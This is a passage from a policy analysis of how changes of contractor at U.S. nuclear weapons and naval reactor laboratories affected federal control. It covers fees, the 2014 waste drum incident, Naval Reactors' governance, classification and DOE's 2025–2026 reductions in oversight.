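| New fee as a share of that funding | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| All added costs per year | About $140 million | About $70 million |
| Added costs as a share of that funding | 8.3% | 6.1% |

The fee shares are rough for two reasons. First, the funding figures leave out DOE's money for environmental cleanup and everything that other agencies paid, so the fee was a smaller share of each laboratory's full budget. If Los Alamos spent about $2 billion a year, as Gusterson reports, its share was closer to 3 percent. Second, the fees varied with performance. In fiscal year 2010, according to the National Research Council committee, LANS earned $44 million of the $54 million that depended on its ratings, plus a fixed fee of about $22 million, which would put its share at 3.9 percent. Livermore's operator earned $25.7 million in incentive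 fees that year, according to NNSA's performance evaluation, *FY2010 LLNL PER*, plus a fixed fee of $12.5 million, for a share of 3.3 percent.

The committee called the fee a small fraction of the operating budget and found no evidence that managers had distorted the science to earn more of it. But the fee can still matter a great deal to the companies that own a laboratory's operator, because it is their reward for doing the work. About 70 percent of the fee at both laboratories depended on NNSA's yearly ratings. No more than 10 percent of the performance fee typically depended directly on the quality of science and engineering.

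The higher fee therefore gave the government more power over the operator. John Browne, who directed Los Alamos from 1997 to 2003, predicted in Mother Jones' *Privatizing Apocalypse* (2006) that the new managers would necessarily focus on whatever product the government wanted, because much more money would be at stake.

### The dispute over for-profit operators

Staff critics thought the new incentives were harming the laboratories. They told Lucibella and Levine that science was no longer the top priority and that employees avoided projects with uncertain results. Some said the contract encouraged people to underreport accidents to make evaluations look good. Many spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals. Livermore's chief research officer replied that science still came first, and pointed to the laboratory's recent awards and the newly completed National Ignition Facility.

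The National Research Council committee asked critics for specific examples of the fee distorting scientific decisions and received none. It also questioned the three laboratory directors and was convinced that they put the public interest first. The directors' assurances are weak evidence because they worked for the companies whose fees were at issue. The lack of examples is stronger evidence, although people who feared for their jobs may have been reluctant to give any.

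After two of the committee's members testified to Congress, Gusterson (2012), in *Weapons labs and the inconvenient truth*, accused them of a double standard. They dismissed complaints about Bechtel as anecdotes, he wrote, but relied on the same kind of testimony to show that NNSA was damaging morale. They also cited stable turnover to show that the new managers had done no harm. Gusterson replied that the same evidence would then show that NNSA had done no harm either, and that unhappy scientists might have stayed only because the recession left them few other jobs.

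Gusterson is right that the committee treated similar evidence differently, and the comparison with Sandia only partly justifies this. His own case rests largely on conversations with laboratory staff, as he admits. He and the committee agree that federal officials were micromanaging the laboratories, but disagree about whether the companies made things worse.

Gusterson also cited a newspaper report that Livermore's peer-reviewed articles had fallen from 1,400 in 2005 to 800 in 2010, a drop of 43 percent. The committee's figures show a smaller decline, from 1,296 to 910, or 30 percent. Much of it may reflect the smaller workforce, since articles fell by 26 percent from 2006 to 2010, while staff had fallen by about 22 percent. Los Alamos, which had avoided major layoffs, published 2,079 peer-reviewed papers in fiscal year 2011, its highest total since 2006. These counts do not support the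 idea that corporate management made individual scientists much less productive, though they cannot show whether the scientists were taking fewer risks.

The critics have a stronger case on cost. Gusterson argued that returning Los Alamos to the university would free $275 million a year for science, a figure he reached by adding the higher fee to Anastasio's estimate of $225 million for new taxes and benefits. The committee's total for Los Alamos was only about half as large. It also found that the government saved large sums elsewhere, partly because DOE paid less into the university's pension system. So the change cost taxpayers less than it cost the laboratories. But the laboratories did not receive those savings, and the extra costs would have hurt them even if Bechtel's managers had cared more about science than about their bonuses. At Livermore, those costs contributed to the layoffs.

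Hecker's account makes it harder to blame any single operator. He told Lucibella and Levine that the way the government and its contractor ran Los Alamos was already broken when he left in 1997, and that excessive security, NNSA and the for-profit contract had all made it worse. Greg Mello, whose Los Alamos Study Group has long scrutinized the laboratory from outside, blamed the laboratory's own culture, which he described to The American Conservative as "deeply arrogant." Gusterson thinks politicians used the same charge to justify harmful reforms.

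### The waste drum and the return to nonprofit management

The National Research Council committee recommended in its first report that NNSA and Congress stop giving special attention to safety and security at the laboratories, because both had improved enough. Two years later, in 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico. A LANS subcontractor had packed the drum badly. The leak closed the repository for about three years, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication.

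LANS lost its contract because of the accident. Options in the contract could have kept LANS at Los Alamos until 2026. Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018) explains that NNSA decided to let the contract expire in 2017 after three years of unsatisfactory ratings. NNSA then extended it by a year because it was still choosing a new operator for Sandia, and again to leave time for a four-month transition. It therefore took the government more than four years after the drum burst to remove LANS.

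DOE reduced the job before the new operator took over. In April 2018 it moved the cleanup of Cold War waste from the laboratory's contract to a separate company, under a ten-year deal worth nearly $1.4 billion. One of that company's parents, BWX Technologies, was also a partner in LANS.

Four teams bid for the main contract, and Bechtel and the University of California were now rivals. Bechtel bid with Purdue University, while the University of California joined Battelle and Texas A&M University to form Triad National Security. The three members own Triad in equal shares, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018). Triad won in June and took over on November 1. The university had gone from running the laboratory alone to sharing control with Bechtel, and then to owning a third of the new operator.

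Triad had to hire all of the laboratory's staff when it took over Los Alamos from LANS, and it sent out 10,200 job offers, according to Thomas Mason, the incoming director (Leone 2018, *Triad Still on Track to Take Over Los Alamos on Nov. 1*). A few managers returned to the companies that had sent them, and Mason did not expect many other people to leave. Some senior managers stayed, including Michael Bernardin, who managed weapons physics under LANS and moved to a similar position in charge of weapons design under Triad (Leone 2018, *Triad Identifies 11 More Future Los Alamos Execs*).

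Mason argued that a nonprofit operator would avoid the conflicting corporate loyalties that had divided its predecessor's team. His view may have had merit, but he was defending his own company's bid. Nearly the same group of companies was still running Livermore as LLNS, and the government had not taken its contract away, which complicates his argument. The return to nonprofit management also did not immediately remove the new taxes. Leone's *Triad Takes Over at Los Alamos* (2018) reported that Triad was not yet tax-exempt and would pay New Mexico about $20 million a year.

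NNSA has since used contract options to keep Triad at Los Alamos until October 2028, according to GovCon Wire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period* (2022). It has also become less insistent on competition. At Sandia, it extended the contract of Honeywell's subsidiary, possibly until April 2037, without inviting other offers, as Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* reported.

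### Scoring the three handovers

The table shows whether each kind of federal control stayed the same, tightened or loosened around the time of the handover.

| Kind of control | Los Alamos, 2006 | Livermore, 2007 | Los Alamos, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of site and materials | Same | Same | Same |
| Choice of work and budget | Same | Same | Tightened slightly, as DOE moved cleanup to another contractor |
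| Classification | Same | Same | Same |
| Access of people | Same | Same | Same |
| Operating oversight | Tightened | Tightened | No clear change |

No kind of control clearly loosened. The scores for ownership, classification and access rest mainly on law, which gave the new companies no powers the university had lacked. The table cannot rule out a small change in how carefully staff marked documents or enforced the need-to-know rule, because such a change might have gone unnoticed.

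The scores for choice of work are less certain. The National Research Council committee agreed with laboratory staff that the government was specifying more of their tasks. It also found that Congress and NNSA had split the weapons budget into so many restricted categories that managers had little left for research they chose themselves. Federal control did tighten, but the committee attributed this to decisions made above the laboratories, so it does not count here as an effect of the new contracts.

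Accounts conflict on whether the new contracts tightened federal oversight of operations. Terry Wallace, a senior manager at Los Alamos who later became its director, said that federal expectations were "extraordinarily different" on June 1, 2006, from what they had been the day before. He said the yearly contract rewarded compliance with DOE regulations, which covered details as small as buying bottled water. The committee saw no sign that the contracts required so much bureaucracy. Richard Mies, a retired admiral who helped lead a later reform panel, sided with Wallace. Exchange Monitor quoted him in 2014 as partly blaming a fee structure that "invites detailed, transactional, compliance-based oversight." Oversight had been tightening since 1999, and the new contracts probably added to this by giving NNSA more money to withhold.

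The 2018 contract may have weakened that financial pressure. According to Exchange Monitor, LANS could at one point earn about $74 million a year, while Triad's ceiling was $50 million. Leone gave a lower figure for Triad of $30 million, not counting work outside the core weapons mission. A smaller fee leaves NNSA with less money to withhold, though Triad also knew that LANS had lost the whole contract.

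The public could see less of this oversight after the first handovers. Until 2008 the operators of Los Alamos and Livermore published reports of more than fifty pages on how well each laboratory had met its goals. From 2009, according to Lucibella and Levine, they released one-page summaries, citing concerns about proprietary information. NNSA continued to rate the operators in detail, so the government gave up none of its control.

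## The naval reactor laboratories at Bettis and Knolls

General Electric and Westinghouse each ran a naval reactor laboratory for about half a century, and both had left by 1999. The naval laboratories have had four handovers since 1993, none of them after a public crisis like the missing disks or the burst waste drum at Los Alamos. They provide a different test of whether federal control survives a change of operator, because each handover brought in a new parent company and because a separate federal office, with its own legal footing, supervises the work.

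### Four handovers

Knolls began as a support laboratory for the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. General Electric set it up in 1946 under a contract with the Manhattan District, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over the contract in 1947, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory (KAPL)*. The laboratory's first job was to help separate plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. In the early 1950s, still under General Electric, it turned to ship reactors, which became its only work.

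General Electric sold its aerospace business in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE to Swap Preferred Stock for Lockheed Martin Units*, and Knolls probably went with it. *Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory*, a page by the law firm Lipsitz Ponterio, says that Martin Marietta took over the laboratory that year and became part of Lockheed Martin in 1995. Defense Daily's *DoE Consolidates Bettis, Knoll Contracts Under Bechtel* also reported, in 2008, that KAPL, Inc., a Lockheed Martin unit, had run Knolls since 1993.

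The Navy's contract seems to have passed to the new owner. Aviation Week's notice *KAPL, Inc* (1998) reports more work for KAPL, Inc. under contract N00024-91-C-4355, and the "91" stands for fiscal year 1991, when General Electric still ran the laboratory. If the contract did pass to the new owner, a corporate sale changed the operator of a naval reactor laboratory without any competition.

Bettis stands on Pittsburgh's first airfield. According to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory*, Westinghouse bought the land and began naval work there in 1948, though the date is often given as 1949. The government must have acquired the site later, because it owned Bettis by 1998. That year it first asked other companies to bid, after fifty years of awarding Westinghouse the contracts without competition.

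Six companies bid, and DOE and the Navy chose Bechtel on August 13, 1998. Westinghouse protested to GAO, the congressional audit agency that also hears disputes over federal contracts. GAO rejected the protest that December (*Westinghouse Government and Environmental Services Company, Inc*, 1998), and Bechtel took over early in 1999. Bechtel (1999) reported more than 2,900 employees at Bettis and its branches in Idaho and South Carolina.

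Ten years later the government held a single competition to operate both laboratories. Bechtel won again, and on February 1, 2009 it replaced Lockheed Martin at Knolls. The two laboratories would share an operator but keep "complete technical independence," according to NNSA's *Bechtel Marine Propulsion Selected to Manage Bettis and Knolls (KAPL) Atomic Power* (2008). Bechtel (2013) announced that extensions would keep it in place until September 30, 2018.

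Fluor Marine Propulsion, a subsidiary of the engineering company Fluor, has run both laboratories since October 1, 2018. It won the work in another open competition, according to NAVSEA's *Naval Reactors awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC* (2018). The name Naval Nuclear Laboratory now covers both laboratories, as well as a site in West Milton, New York, and a facility in Idaho. Fluor holds one contract with DOE and another with the Navy, together worth about $30 billion over ten years if the government uses every option.

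The Department of Energy's contract with Fluor, *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, has a first term that ended in September 2023 and a five-year option that ends on September 30, 2028. The government has evidently used the option, since it is still giving Fluor work. On September 24, 2026, the Navy added $2.409 billion to its own contract with the company, according to Defense Daily's *Fluor Marine Propulsion Wins $2.4 Billion Naval Nuclear Propulsion Contract Mod*. *Fluor subsidiary nabs $2.4B Navy nuclear contract* (Obando, 2026) reported that about 47 percent of the work will take place in Pittsburgh, 45 percent in Schenectady and the rest in Idaho Falls. The department's contract cannot run longer than ten years after the transition, so keeping Fluor past 2028 would take a new contract or a change to this one.

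### One director in two departments

Admiral Hyman Rickover built the Navy's reactor program in the late 1940s and ran it until the end of January 1982. The next day President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which established a formal office based on Rickover's way of working. The order's stated purpose was to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices" (Reagan Library, 1982).

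The order puts one director in charge of two organizations, one in DOE and one in the Navy. The director needs a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and may be a civilian or a naval officer. The President must approve the appointment. The term is eight years, and the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can shorten or extend it only if both agree. A director who serves a full term will usually outlast the officials who made the appointment.

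His authority covers the whole life of a reactor, including research, design, construction, testing, operation, refueling, repair and final disposal. He directly supervises Bettis and Knolls, sets and enforces safety standards for workers and the public, helps select and train the people who run the reactors, and oversees security and spending. For nuclear weapons, several bodies share these powers. NNSA pays for a warhead and supervises its design, the Department of Defense is the customer, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety from outside.

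A later president could ordinarily cancel an executive order, so Congress protected this one in a 1984 defense act. The current provision, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, keeps the order in force "until changed by law." Congress moved the provision to the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces in December 2025.

Congress protected the office again when it created NNSA. The director became a deputy administrator of the new agency but kept every function under the order (OpenJurist, *50 USC 2406*). The U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* gives the head of NNSA authority over the agency's programs, including the weapons laboratories' contracts, but not over the director's functions. The reorganization barely changed the naval chain of command, though Siegfried Hecker thought it had added a layer of bureaucracy at Los Alamos.

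The director deals with the operator through resident field offices, whose staff watch the work. The Naval Reactors Laboratory Field Office is in West Mifflin, the Pittsburgh suburb where Bettis stands. It issued the solicitation that Bechtel won, the Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2008), and ten years later issued the one that Fluor won. Only the government's contracting officers can accept work that falls short of the specification, waive a requirement or change a term of the contract. Fluor also needs their written approval to replace the subsidiary that does the work.

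The government and its contractor know each other well. Fluor's contract holds one executive responsible for the subsidiary's performance. In 2018 that executive was Tom D'Agostino, who had headed NNSA when it announced Bechtel's win in 2008. His move to Fluor is less awkward than it sounds, because as administrator he had no authority over the director's functions. But he knew how the agency worked, and federal ownership of the site does not offset that kind of advantage.

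### What the government asked of Bechtel

Westinghouse's protest left a detailed public record of the 1998 competition. GAO held a hearing and reviewed the evaluators' scoring point by point.

The six bidders for Bettis competed on price only through their fee. The government did not ask them to estimate the cost of running the laboratory, saying that it controlled "the vast majority" of those costs and already understood them. The most important criterion was "independent technical judgment," meaning the laboratory's ability to give Naval Reactors its honest opinion of a reactor regardless of its parent company's interests.

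The winner therefore had to create a separate company that would work only for the naval program. It could not transfer any of that company's shares without the government's approval, so a sale like General Electric's in 1993 would have needed federal consent. The parent company had to stay out of Bettis's affairs except where its legal duties as owner required otherwise. When buying, Bettis had to treat other Bechtel businesses like any other supplier, and the government had to approve larger subcontracts. Every employee would move to the new company with equivalent pay and benefits.

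Westinghouse lost to Bechtel, 282.75 points to 357.25. The evaluators praised Westinghouse's record at Bettis, but its proposal did not explain how a separate board would relate to the laboratory's general manager. Westinghouse's parent was about to sell it, and Westinghouse could not guarantee that the unknown buyer would not interfere with Bettis. Its pension plan for Bettis was only about 55 percent funded. It had received 43 notices of environmental violations, and it had chosen reporting dates that left out a fatal accident.

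Westinghouse objected that Bechtel would pay Bettis managers bonuses out of company-wide profits, which might tempt them to favor the parent. GAO was not persuaded, because Bechtel would rate the managers on how well they served the naval program, and the fee was fixed, so there was "nothing that a Bettis manager could really do to affect the profit." This answers the worry about the fee, but a manager who hoped to move elsewhere in Bechtel later might still have considered the parent's wishes. Bechtel's promise that its other companies would not recruit from Bettis, which the evaluators counted as a strength, would have reduced that temptation.

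### Fees and federal expertise

Bechtel's fee for Bettis was $79 million over ten years, on estimated costs of up to $6.25 billion. Westinghouse had offered to do the job for a fee of $58.4 million. The government accepted the higher fee because it thought biased technical advice could lead to expensive rework in shipyards or repairs to reactors around the world.

| | Los Alamos and Livermore | Bettis and Knolls |
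|---|---|---|
| Federal head | NNSA administrator | Naval Reactors director, with an eight-year term |
| How the government set the fee | About 70% depended on yearly ratings | Fixed in advance |
| Size of the fee | About 3.5% of DOE's science and engineering funding, 2010 | About 1.3% of estimated costs, Bettis, 1998 |
| Why operators changed | Management failures, required competition, a waste accident | A corporate sale, then open competitions |
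| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Has oversight | Has none |

Fluor's fee is also fixed, so it does not change if actual costs differ from the estimate. A contract formula produces an annual amount, and Fluor agreed to take half of it. The government can still reduce the fee after serious failures in safety or security, and could have declined to use the option in 2023. But it does not grade the operator every year and pay accordingly, as NNSA did at Los Alamos. The government therefore doesn't seem to need large performance payments to keep close control. If Richard Mies was right that such payments invite petty supervision, the naval laboratories may be better off without them.

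A common explanation for the naval laboratories' quieter history is that Naval Reactors employs engineers who can judge the work themselves. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the National Research Council committee found that only about a tenth of the site office worked on the mission. In 2014, the reform panel that Mies helped lead took Naval Reactors as one of its models of good federal management, although Mies had spent his career in nuclear submarines and may have been inclined to admire it.

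The 1998 competition partly supports this. Naval Reactors knew its costs well enough to do without bidders' estimates, and its evaluators examined in detail how a laboratory manager should relate to a corporate board. But they paid a premium for independent advice from the contractor, so they evidently did not think their own expertise could replace that advice.

Other differences from Los Alamos could explain as much. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* describes Bettis and Knolls as "devoted solely to naval nuclear propulsion work" and puts their combined staff at nearly 8,000. Los Alamos does basic science and much other work for many customers, so more can go wrong there and more people can disagree about its purpose. The Navy also finds out whether a reactor works by using it at sea, whereas the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992.

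Strong technical staff is a plausible cause, but with only two laboratories, both under the same office, there is no way to separate its effect from those of the other possible causes. The lack of scandal is also weaker evidence than it seems, because fewer outsiders are in a position to expose a problem. Naval Reactors enforces its own safety rules, and the outside board that reports on Los Alamos has no authority over Bettis or Knolls.

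With that caution, there is no sign that any of the four handovers weakened any of the five kinds of control. DOE still owns the sites, and the director still chooses the work and supervises it. The evidence is weakest for Knolls in 1993, when the government does not seem to have picked the new operator, and strongest for Bettis in 1999, when the government used the competition to separate the laboratory further from its parent company.

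### Naval nuclear propulsion information

The Navy and DOE protect a category called naval nuclear propulsion information. It covers the design, manufacture, testing, operation and repair of the propulsion plants in nuclear-powered ships, along with the facilities on land that support them. Some of it, such as the design of a submarine's reactor core, is classified, either as Restricted Data or as national security information.

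The rest is unclassified but still controlled. Shipyards and parts suppliers need some of this information for ordinary work, and clearing all their employees would be slow and expensive. A repair manual for a propulsion-plant valve might therefore be unclassified. A shipyard worker could read it without a clearance, but only if he were a U.S. citizen who needed it for his job. His employer could not post it online or show it to a foreign supplier. Export-control law separately forbids sending such technical data abroad without permission.

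The government defines both kinds of information by subject, so neither depends on who runs Bettis. The same rules cover shipyards that have never operated a laboratory. Restricted Data is secret by statute, with or without a contract, but the handling rules for the unclassified kind apply to a company mainly through its contract. The government therefore has to write them into each new contract, and Fluor's has a clause for this purpose. Without it, export law would still have applied, but some of the other protections might have lapsed.

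One risk of a strong technical staff in government is that more government employees have access to secrets they could sell. One of the best-known recent breaches involved Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer who worked for Naval Reactors. He tried to sell secrets about the reactors of Virginia-class submarines to a foreign country but ended up dealing with an undercover FBI agent. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass on Restricted Data, and in 2022 a federal court sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison.

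### Shippingport

In the 1950s the government used Bettis to help start a civilian nuclear power industry. The laboratory developed the reactor for the Shippingport Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania, which began operating in 1957 as the first full-scale civilian nuclear power plant. The government owned the reactor, while Duquesne Light, a local utility, owned the generating equipment and ran the station under Naval Reactors' supervision. In its first year Shippingport ran for more than 3,000 hours at its full output of 60,000 kilowatts, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, and it provided data for later power stations.

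The government released this knowledge deliberately. In 1958 Naval Reactors, Westinghouse and Duquesne Light published a detailed book on the Shippingport plant. Shippingport had a pressurized water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. This became the most common type of power reactor in the world, and Westinghouse sold many of them while it was still running Bettis.

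The Atomic Energy Commission decided to loosen secrecy here, and Westinghouse ran Bettis both before and after the decision. Congress had already opened power reactors to private owners in 1954, and a civilian industry could hardly have grown without published designs. Submarine reactor cores stayed secret.

Classification rules had less control over what Westinghouse's engineers knew than over documents. A company that designs ship reactors under one contract and sells power reactors under another can benefit from its naval experience even if no secret document leaves the laboratory. The separate company that the government required in 1998 would have made this harder, although the requirement was meant to protect the laboratory's advice rather than its knowledge.

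Naval Reactors kept a civilian role for decades. From 1977 to 1982, it tested a light water breeder reactor at Shippingport that was designed to make more fuel than it used. The 1982 executive order still listed "assigned civilian power reactor programs" among the director's duties.

### Sharing with Britain and Australia

The United States first shared its naval reactor technology with Britain. A 1958 defense agreement allowed the two governments to exchange information on submarine reactors and let Britain buy a complete propulsion plant from Westinghouse for its first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*. Fluor's contract lists the agreement first among its special requirements, so the operator takes on part of an international commitment along with the staff and buildings.

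In September 2021 the United States, Britain and Australia announced AUKUS, a partnership meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Britain could not pass on what it had learned from the United States without American consent. The three governments therefore signed an agreement that November to share naval nuclear propulsion information, and it took effect in February 2022. An agreement that also covers the transfer of reactors and their fuel replaced it in January 2025. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the President must approve such agreements and send them to Congress.

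The government made reactor knowledge public at Shippingport, whereas under AUKUS it shares secret information with a foreign government that has promised to protect it. The information therefore remains classified while more people gain access. Fluor cannot brief an Australian engineer without government approval.

Sharing still carries a risk that the agreement cannot remove, because every additional person who knows a secret could leak it. If the partnership ended, Australia could return the documents, but its engineers would remember what they had learned. The decision to let a second country into the program had nothing to do with a change of operator, since Fluor was running both laboratories when the governments negotiated the agreements and when they took effect.

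## Attempts to reduce federal oversight of the laboratories

Official panels have advised DOE since 1995 to supervise its laboratories less, but their advice led to little change for thirty years. In 2025 and 2026, DOE gave some laboratory directors power over construction projects and rewrote or cancelled dozens of the orders that bind its operators.

### How requirements accumulate

Oversight usually grows after something goes wrong. A disk goes missing or a drum bursts, investigators find that no rule prohibited the mistake or that nobody enforced the rule, and DOE adds a requirement to its operators' contracts. There is no comparable pressure to remove requirements. An official who drops a rule risks being blamed for the next accident, while keeping it takes a few hours from each of thousands of employees.

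Reviews of construction projects grew in this way. DOE adopted more frequent peer reviews around 2011 to correct long-standing failures in managing projects, according to GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*, a July 2026 report to Congress. The construction order in force until August 2026 required outside experts to review any project of $100 million or more at least once a year for most of its life. Some projects take almost twelve years to build, so one could go through about a dozen peer reviews, in addition to separate reviews of its design, cost and schedule.

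The Department of Energy (DOE) has tried giving its rules an expiry date. Its *Safeguards and Security Program* (1995), an order that replaced eleven earlier orders and part of a manual, was due for review after two years and was set to expire in September 1999. In May 2005 DOE was still extending it for another year. The number of security orders then grew again. Hojnacke (2023), a briefing on security policy, reported that DOE had decided to split its main security order, and by the summer of 2026 at least eight orders covered security.

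Such an order is harder to discard because it takes so much work to write. According to Golden (2023), a team of federal and contractor specialists met for more than two years to write the 2021 order on physical protection and received over 2,500 comments. The team accepted most of them, some with changes. Many offices therefore have something in the finished order that they asked for and will defend.

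### Proposals from 1995 to 2015

The first and most radical proposal came in February 1995, when a task force under Robert Galvin, who had led the electronics company Motorola, published *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories*. The task force concluded that DOE's detailed supervision was wasting money and hurting the science, and that minor changes would not help. It wanted the laboratories to operate much like independent nonprofit corporations under boards of trustees. The government would still have paid for the research, but more as a customer than as a manager.

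Neither DOE nor Congress adopted the plan. DOE instead trimmed its orders and set up a Laboratory Operations Board to oversee its own reforms. The task force was asking Congress to keep paying for the laboratories while giving up much of its influence over how they ran, which was probably too much to ask. The plan would also have been awkward for nuclear weapons work, because laboratories acting as independent suppliers could have refused to do it.

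In about 2007 NNSA tried a smaller change at its Kansas City plant, which makes and buys nonnuclear parts for warheads. It let Honeywell, which ran the plant, replace many DOE orders with the standards that commercial manufacturers use. The federal site office cut back its checks on routine work and relied more on the company's own audits. An outside review in 2008 put the first-year savings at $13 million to $14 million.

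GAO reviewed the experiment in 2014 and doubted that other sites could easily copy it. Kansas City's work is mostly nonnuclear and resembles ordinary manufacturing, and federal managers there supported the change. A mistake at the plant might spoil a batch of parts, while a similar mistake with plutonium at Los Alamos could injure people. Savings on the scale of Kansas City's would cover little of the cost of an accident like the burst waste drum.

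In 2014 a panel created by Congress called for stronger federal leadership with fewer federal checks, whereas Galvin had wanted the government to step back. Richard Mies and Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, led the panel. It thought that creating a separate NNSA had failed and wanted to put the agency back under the Secretary of Energy's direct control. It also wanted federal officials to stop checking individual transactions, and recommended replacing large performance fees with fixed fees and longer contracts. Congress left NNSA as a separately organized agency inside DOE.

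A commission on all the national laboratories followed in October 2015, led by Jared Cohon, a former university president, and TJ Glauthier, a former deputy secretary of energy. The commission counted more than 50 reports on the laboratories from the previous four decades, many of which had found the same problems. It mainly advised DOE to decide what the laboratories do and let their operators decide how to do it. DOE adopted parts of this advice, but its main construction order stayed in force until August 2026.

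### Secretary Wright's memorandum

Energy Secretary Chris Wright first sought to reduce federal oversight of construction. His March 2025 memorandum, which the Department of Energy published in *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution* (2025), did not change the rules on security or classification.

A large DOE project needs five approvals, called "critical decisions." The first confirms that the laboratory needs the project, and the last allows it to open. Under the old rules, a federal official made each decision, and more expensive projects required a more senior official. Wright raised the limit for delegating this authority from $50 million to $300 million. DOE's Office of Science, which oversees ten laboratories, took this as permission to delegate the authority to laboratory directors, who work for the operators. The director of Lawrence Berkeley National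 Laboratory, for example, can now approve the next step of a $150 million computing project.

For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, Wright wanted DOE to require independent reviews only at certain decisions, as long as the work was going well. More expensive projects kept the old rules. He also wanted lighter safety procedures for construction subcontractors, fewer federal controls on pay and benefits, and a faster way to approve work for outside customers.

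GAO found that by January 2026 the Office of Science had delegated 20 projects at nine laboratories. The office kept eight others because of staff shortages, poor performance, nuclear hazards or similar problems. The Office of Nuclear Energy delegated two more projects at Idaho National Laboratory.

NNSA, which is part of the department, refused to do the same at the weapons laboratories and plants. Its lawyers advised that approving critical decisions involves "inherently governmental functions," which only federal employees may perform. As of March 2026, it therefore planned to keep federal approval for all 13 of its projects under the $300 million limit. NNSA reduced reviews instead, getting permission in September 2025 to combine some decisions and drop several independent reviews that no statute requires.

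DOE's formal revision of its construction order was still on hold in the spring of 2026, but the department finished it soon after GAO's report came out. The revised order, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), was approved on August 5. It allows federal officials to delegate projects under $300 million to the operator of any laboratory or plant, and larger projects if the risk is relatively low and the operator has a good record. The order does not require NNSA to delegate anything, and the agency's head may set separate policies unless the Secretary objects.

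Officials at the Office of Science argue that laboratory directors were already reviewing the same documents before sending them to the government, so the second approval largely duplicated their review. GAO worries more about losing independent reviews, which can find problems before they become expensive. In 2008 it credited frequent peer reviews with helping the Office of Science manage its projects well. NNSA discovered large cost increases and delays at its new uranium processing facility in Tennessee late, which it attributed partly to poor contractor oversight and unreliable data.

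It is too early to know whether the changes save money. DOE intends to compare streamlined projects with traditional ones of similar scope and complexity by September 2027. But the Office of Science kept some of its most troubled and hazardous projects under federal approval, so the streamlined group could look better even if delegation made no difference.

### The directives of August 2026

DOE had meanwhile begun a wider review of its orders, called Project Velocity. Mark Davis, a deputy director of Los Alamos, told the county council in May 2026 that the review covered roughly 80 orders and was meant to speed up the laboratory's work, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026).

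DOE released the first results on August 13. The first phase revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in Berkeley Lab's operating contract. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), DOE argued that scientists would have more time for their missions, and cited three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO and others. GAO's work only partly supports DOE's case, because GAO has also reported for more than 30 years that DOE supervises its contractors inadequately.

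Many of the revised orders have little to do with secrets. Those added on August 18 to the contract of Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, cover topics such as travel, aviation, research on human subjects and particle accelerator safety. The revisions also changed the rules on work for outside customers and on research that laboratories choose themselves.

The biggest change to security is the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which replaces eight orders on matters such as guards, physical barriers and the tracking of nuclear material. DOE used to prescribe many protections in detail for every site. Under the new order, the operator analyzes its site's risks and writes a security plan that covers protections such as locks, vaults and searches at the gates. A federal official must approve the plan, which then has the legal force of a DOE order, so the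 department can fine an operator that breaks it. The operator can advise on how much risk to accept, but only a federal official can accept it.

Suppose Triad wanted fewer patrols around a storage building at Los Alamos because it had installed better sensors. Once the new order was in its contract, it could ask the federal official responsible for the site to approve the change. Triad could send some of the guards elsewhere only if the official agreed and no law or federal regulation required them.

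A cancelled order still binds the operator until the government removes it from the contract. Fermilab's contract added the new security order and dropped four of the old ones on the same day.

DOE also reissued two orders on use control, the measures that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) covers two especially sensitive categories of weapon data, and *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) covers the weapons themselves. For classification, the new security order refers operators to the Atomic Energy Act, federal regulations and DOE's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), which remains in force.

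| Subject | Change in August 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, vaults and nuclear material | One order replaced eight | A federal official approves each site's plan and accepts its risks |
| Use control data | DOE reissued the order | Readers need special authorization |
| Classification | The security order made no change | The government decides which facts are secret |
| Clearances | The security order made no change | The government decides who is eligible |

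So DOE changed how its operators guard secrets, but not who decides what is secret or who may learn it. The new approach could still cause a leak, because a badly designed vault can expose a warhead drawing even if the drawing is correctly classified.

The new order also relies heavily on the judgment of federal officials at each site, who may be under pressure to maintain production. DOE has its own inspectors to check on these officials. After an administrative change in January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2015) placed the inspectors under the Office of Management, where they may find it harder to challenge a senior official than if they reported to the Secretary. In August, DOE replaced that order too, with *Independent Oversight Program* (2026).

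Bettis and Knolls are a partial exception, because the director of Naval Reactors decides how the new security and construction orders apply to the work under his authority.

### The dispute over safety

Most public criticism has been about safety, not secrecy. In March 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Wright that his department's revisions might affect nuclear safety. Exchange Monitor reported that the board could not say which standards it would review that year because DOE had apparently changed how it managed and communicated revisions. In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained to Congress that DOE had not let it see many draft safety directives and regulations, and that Wright had not answered its request for a solution.

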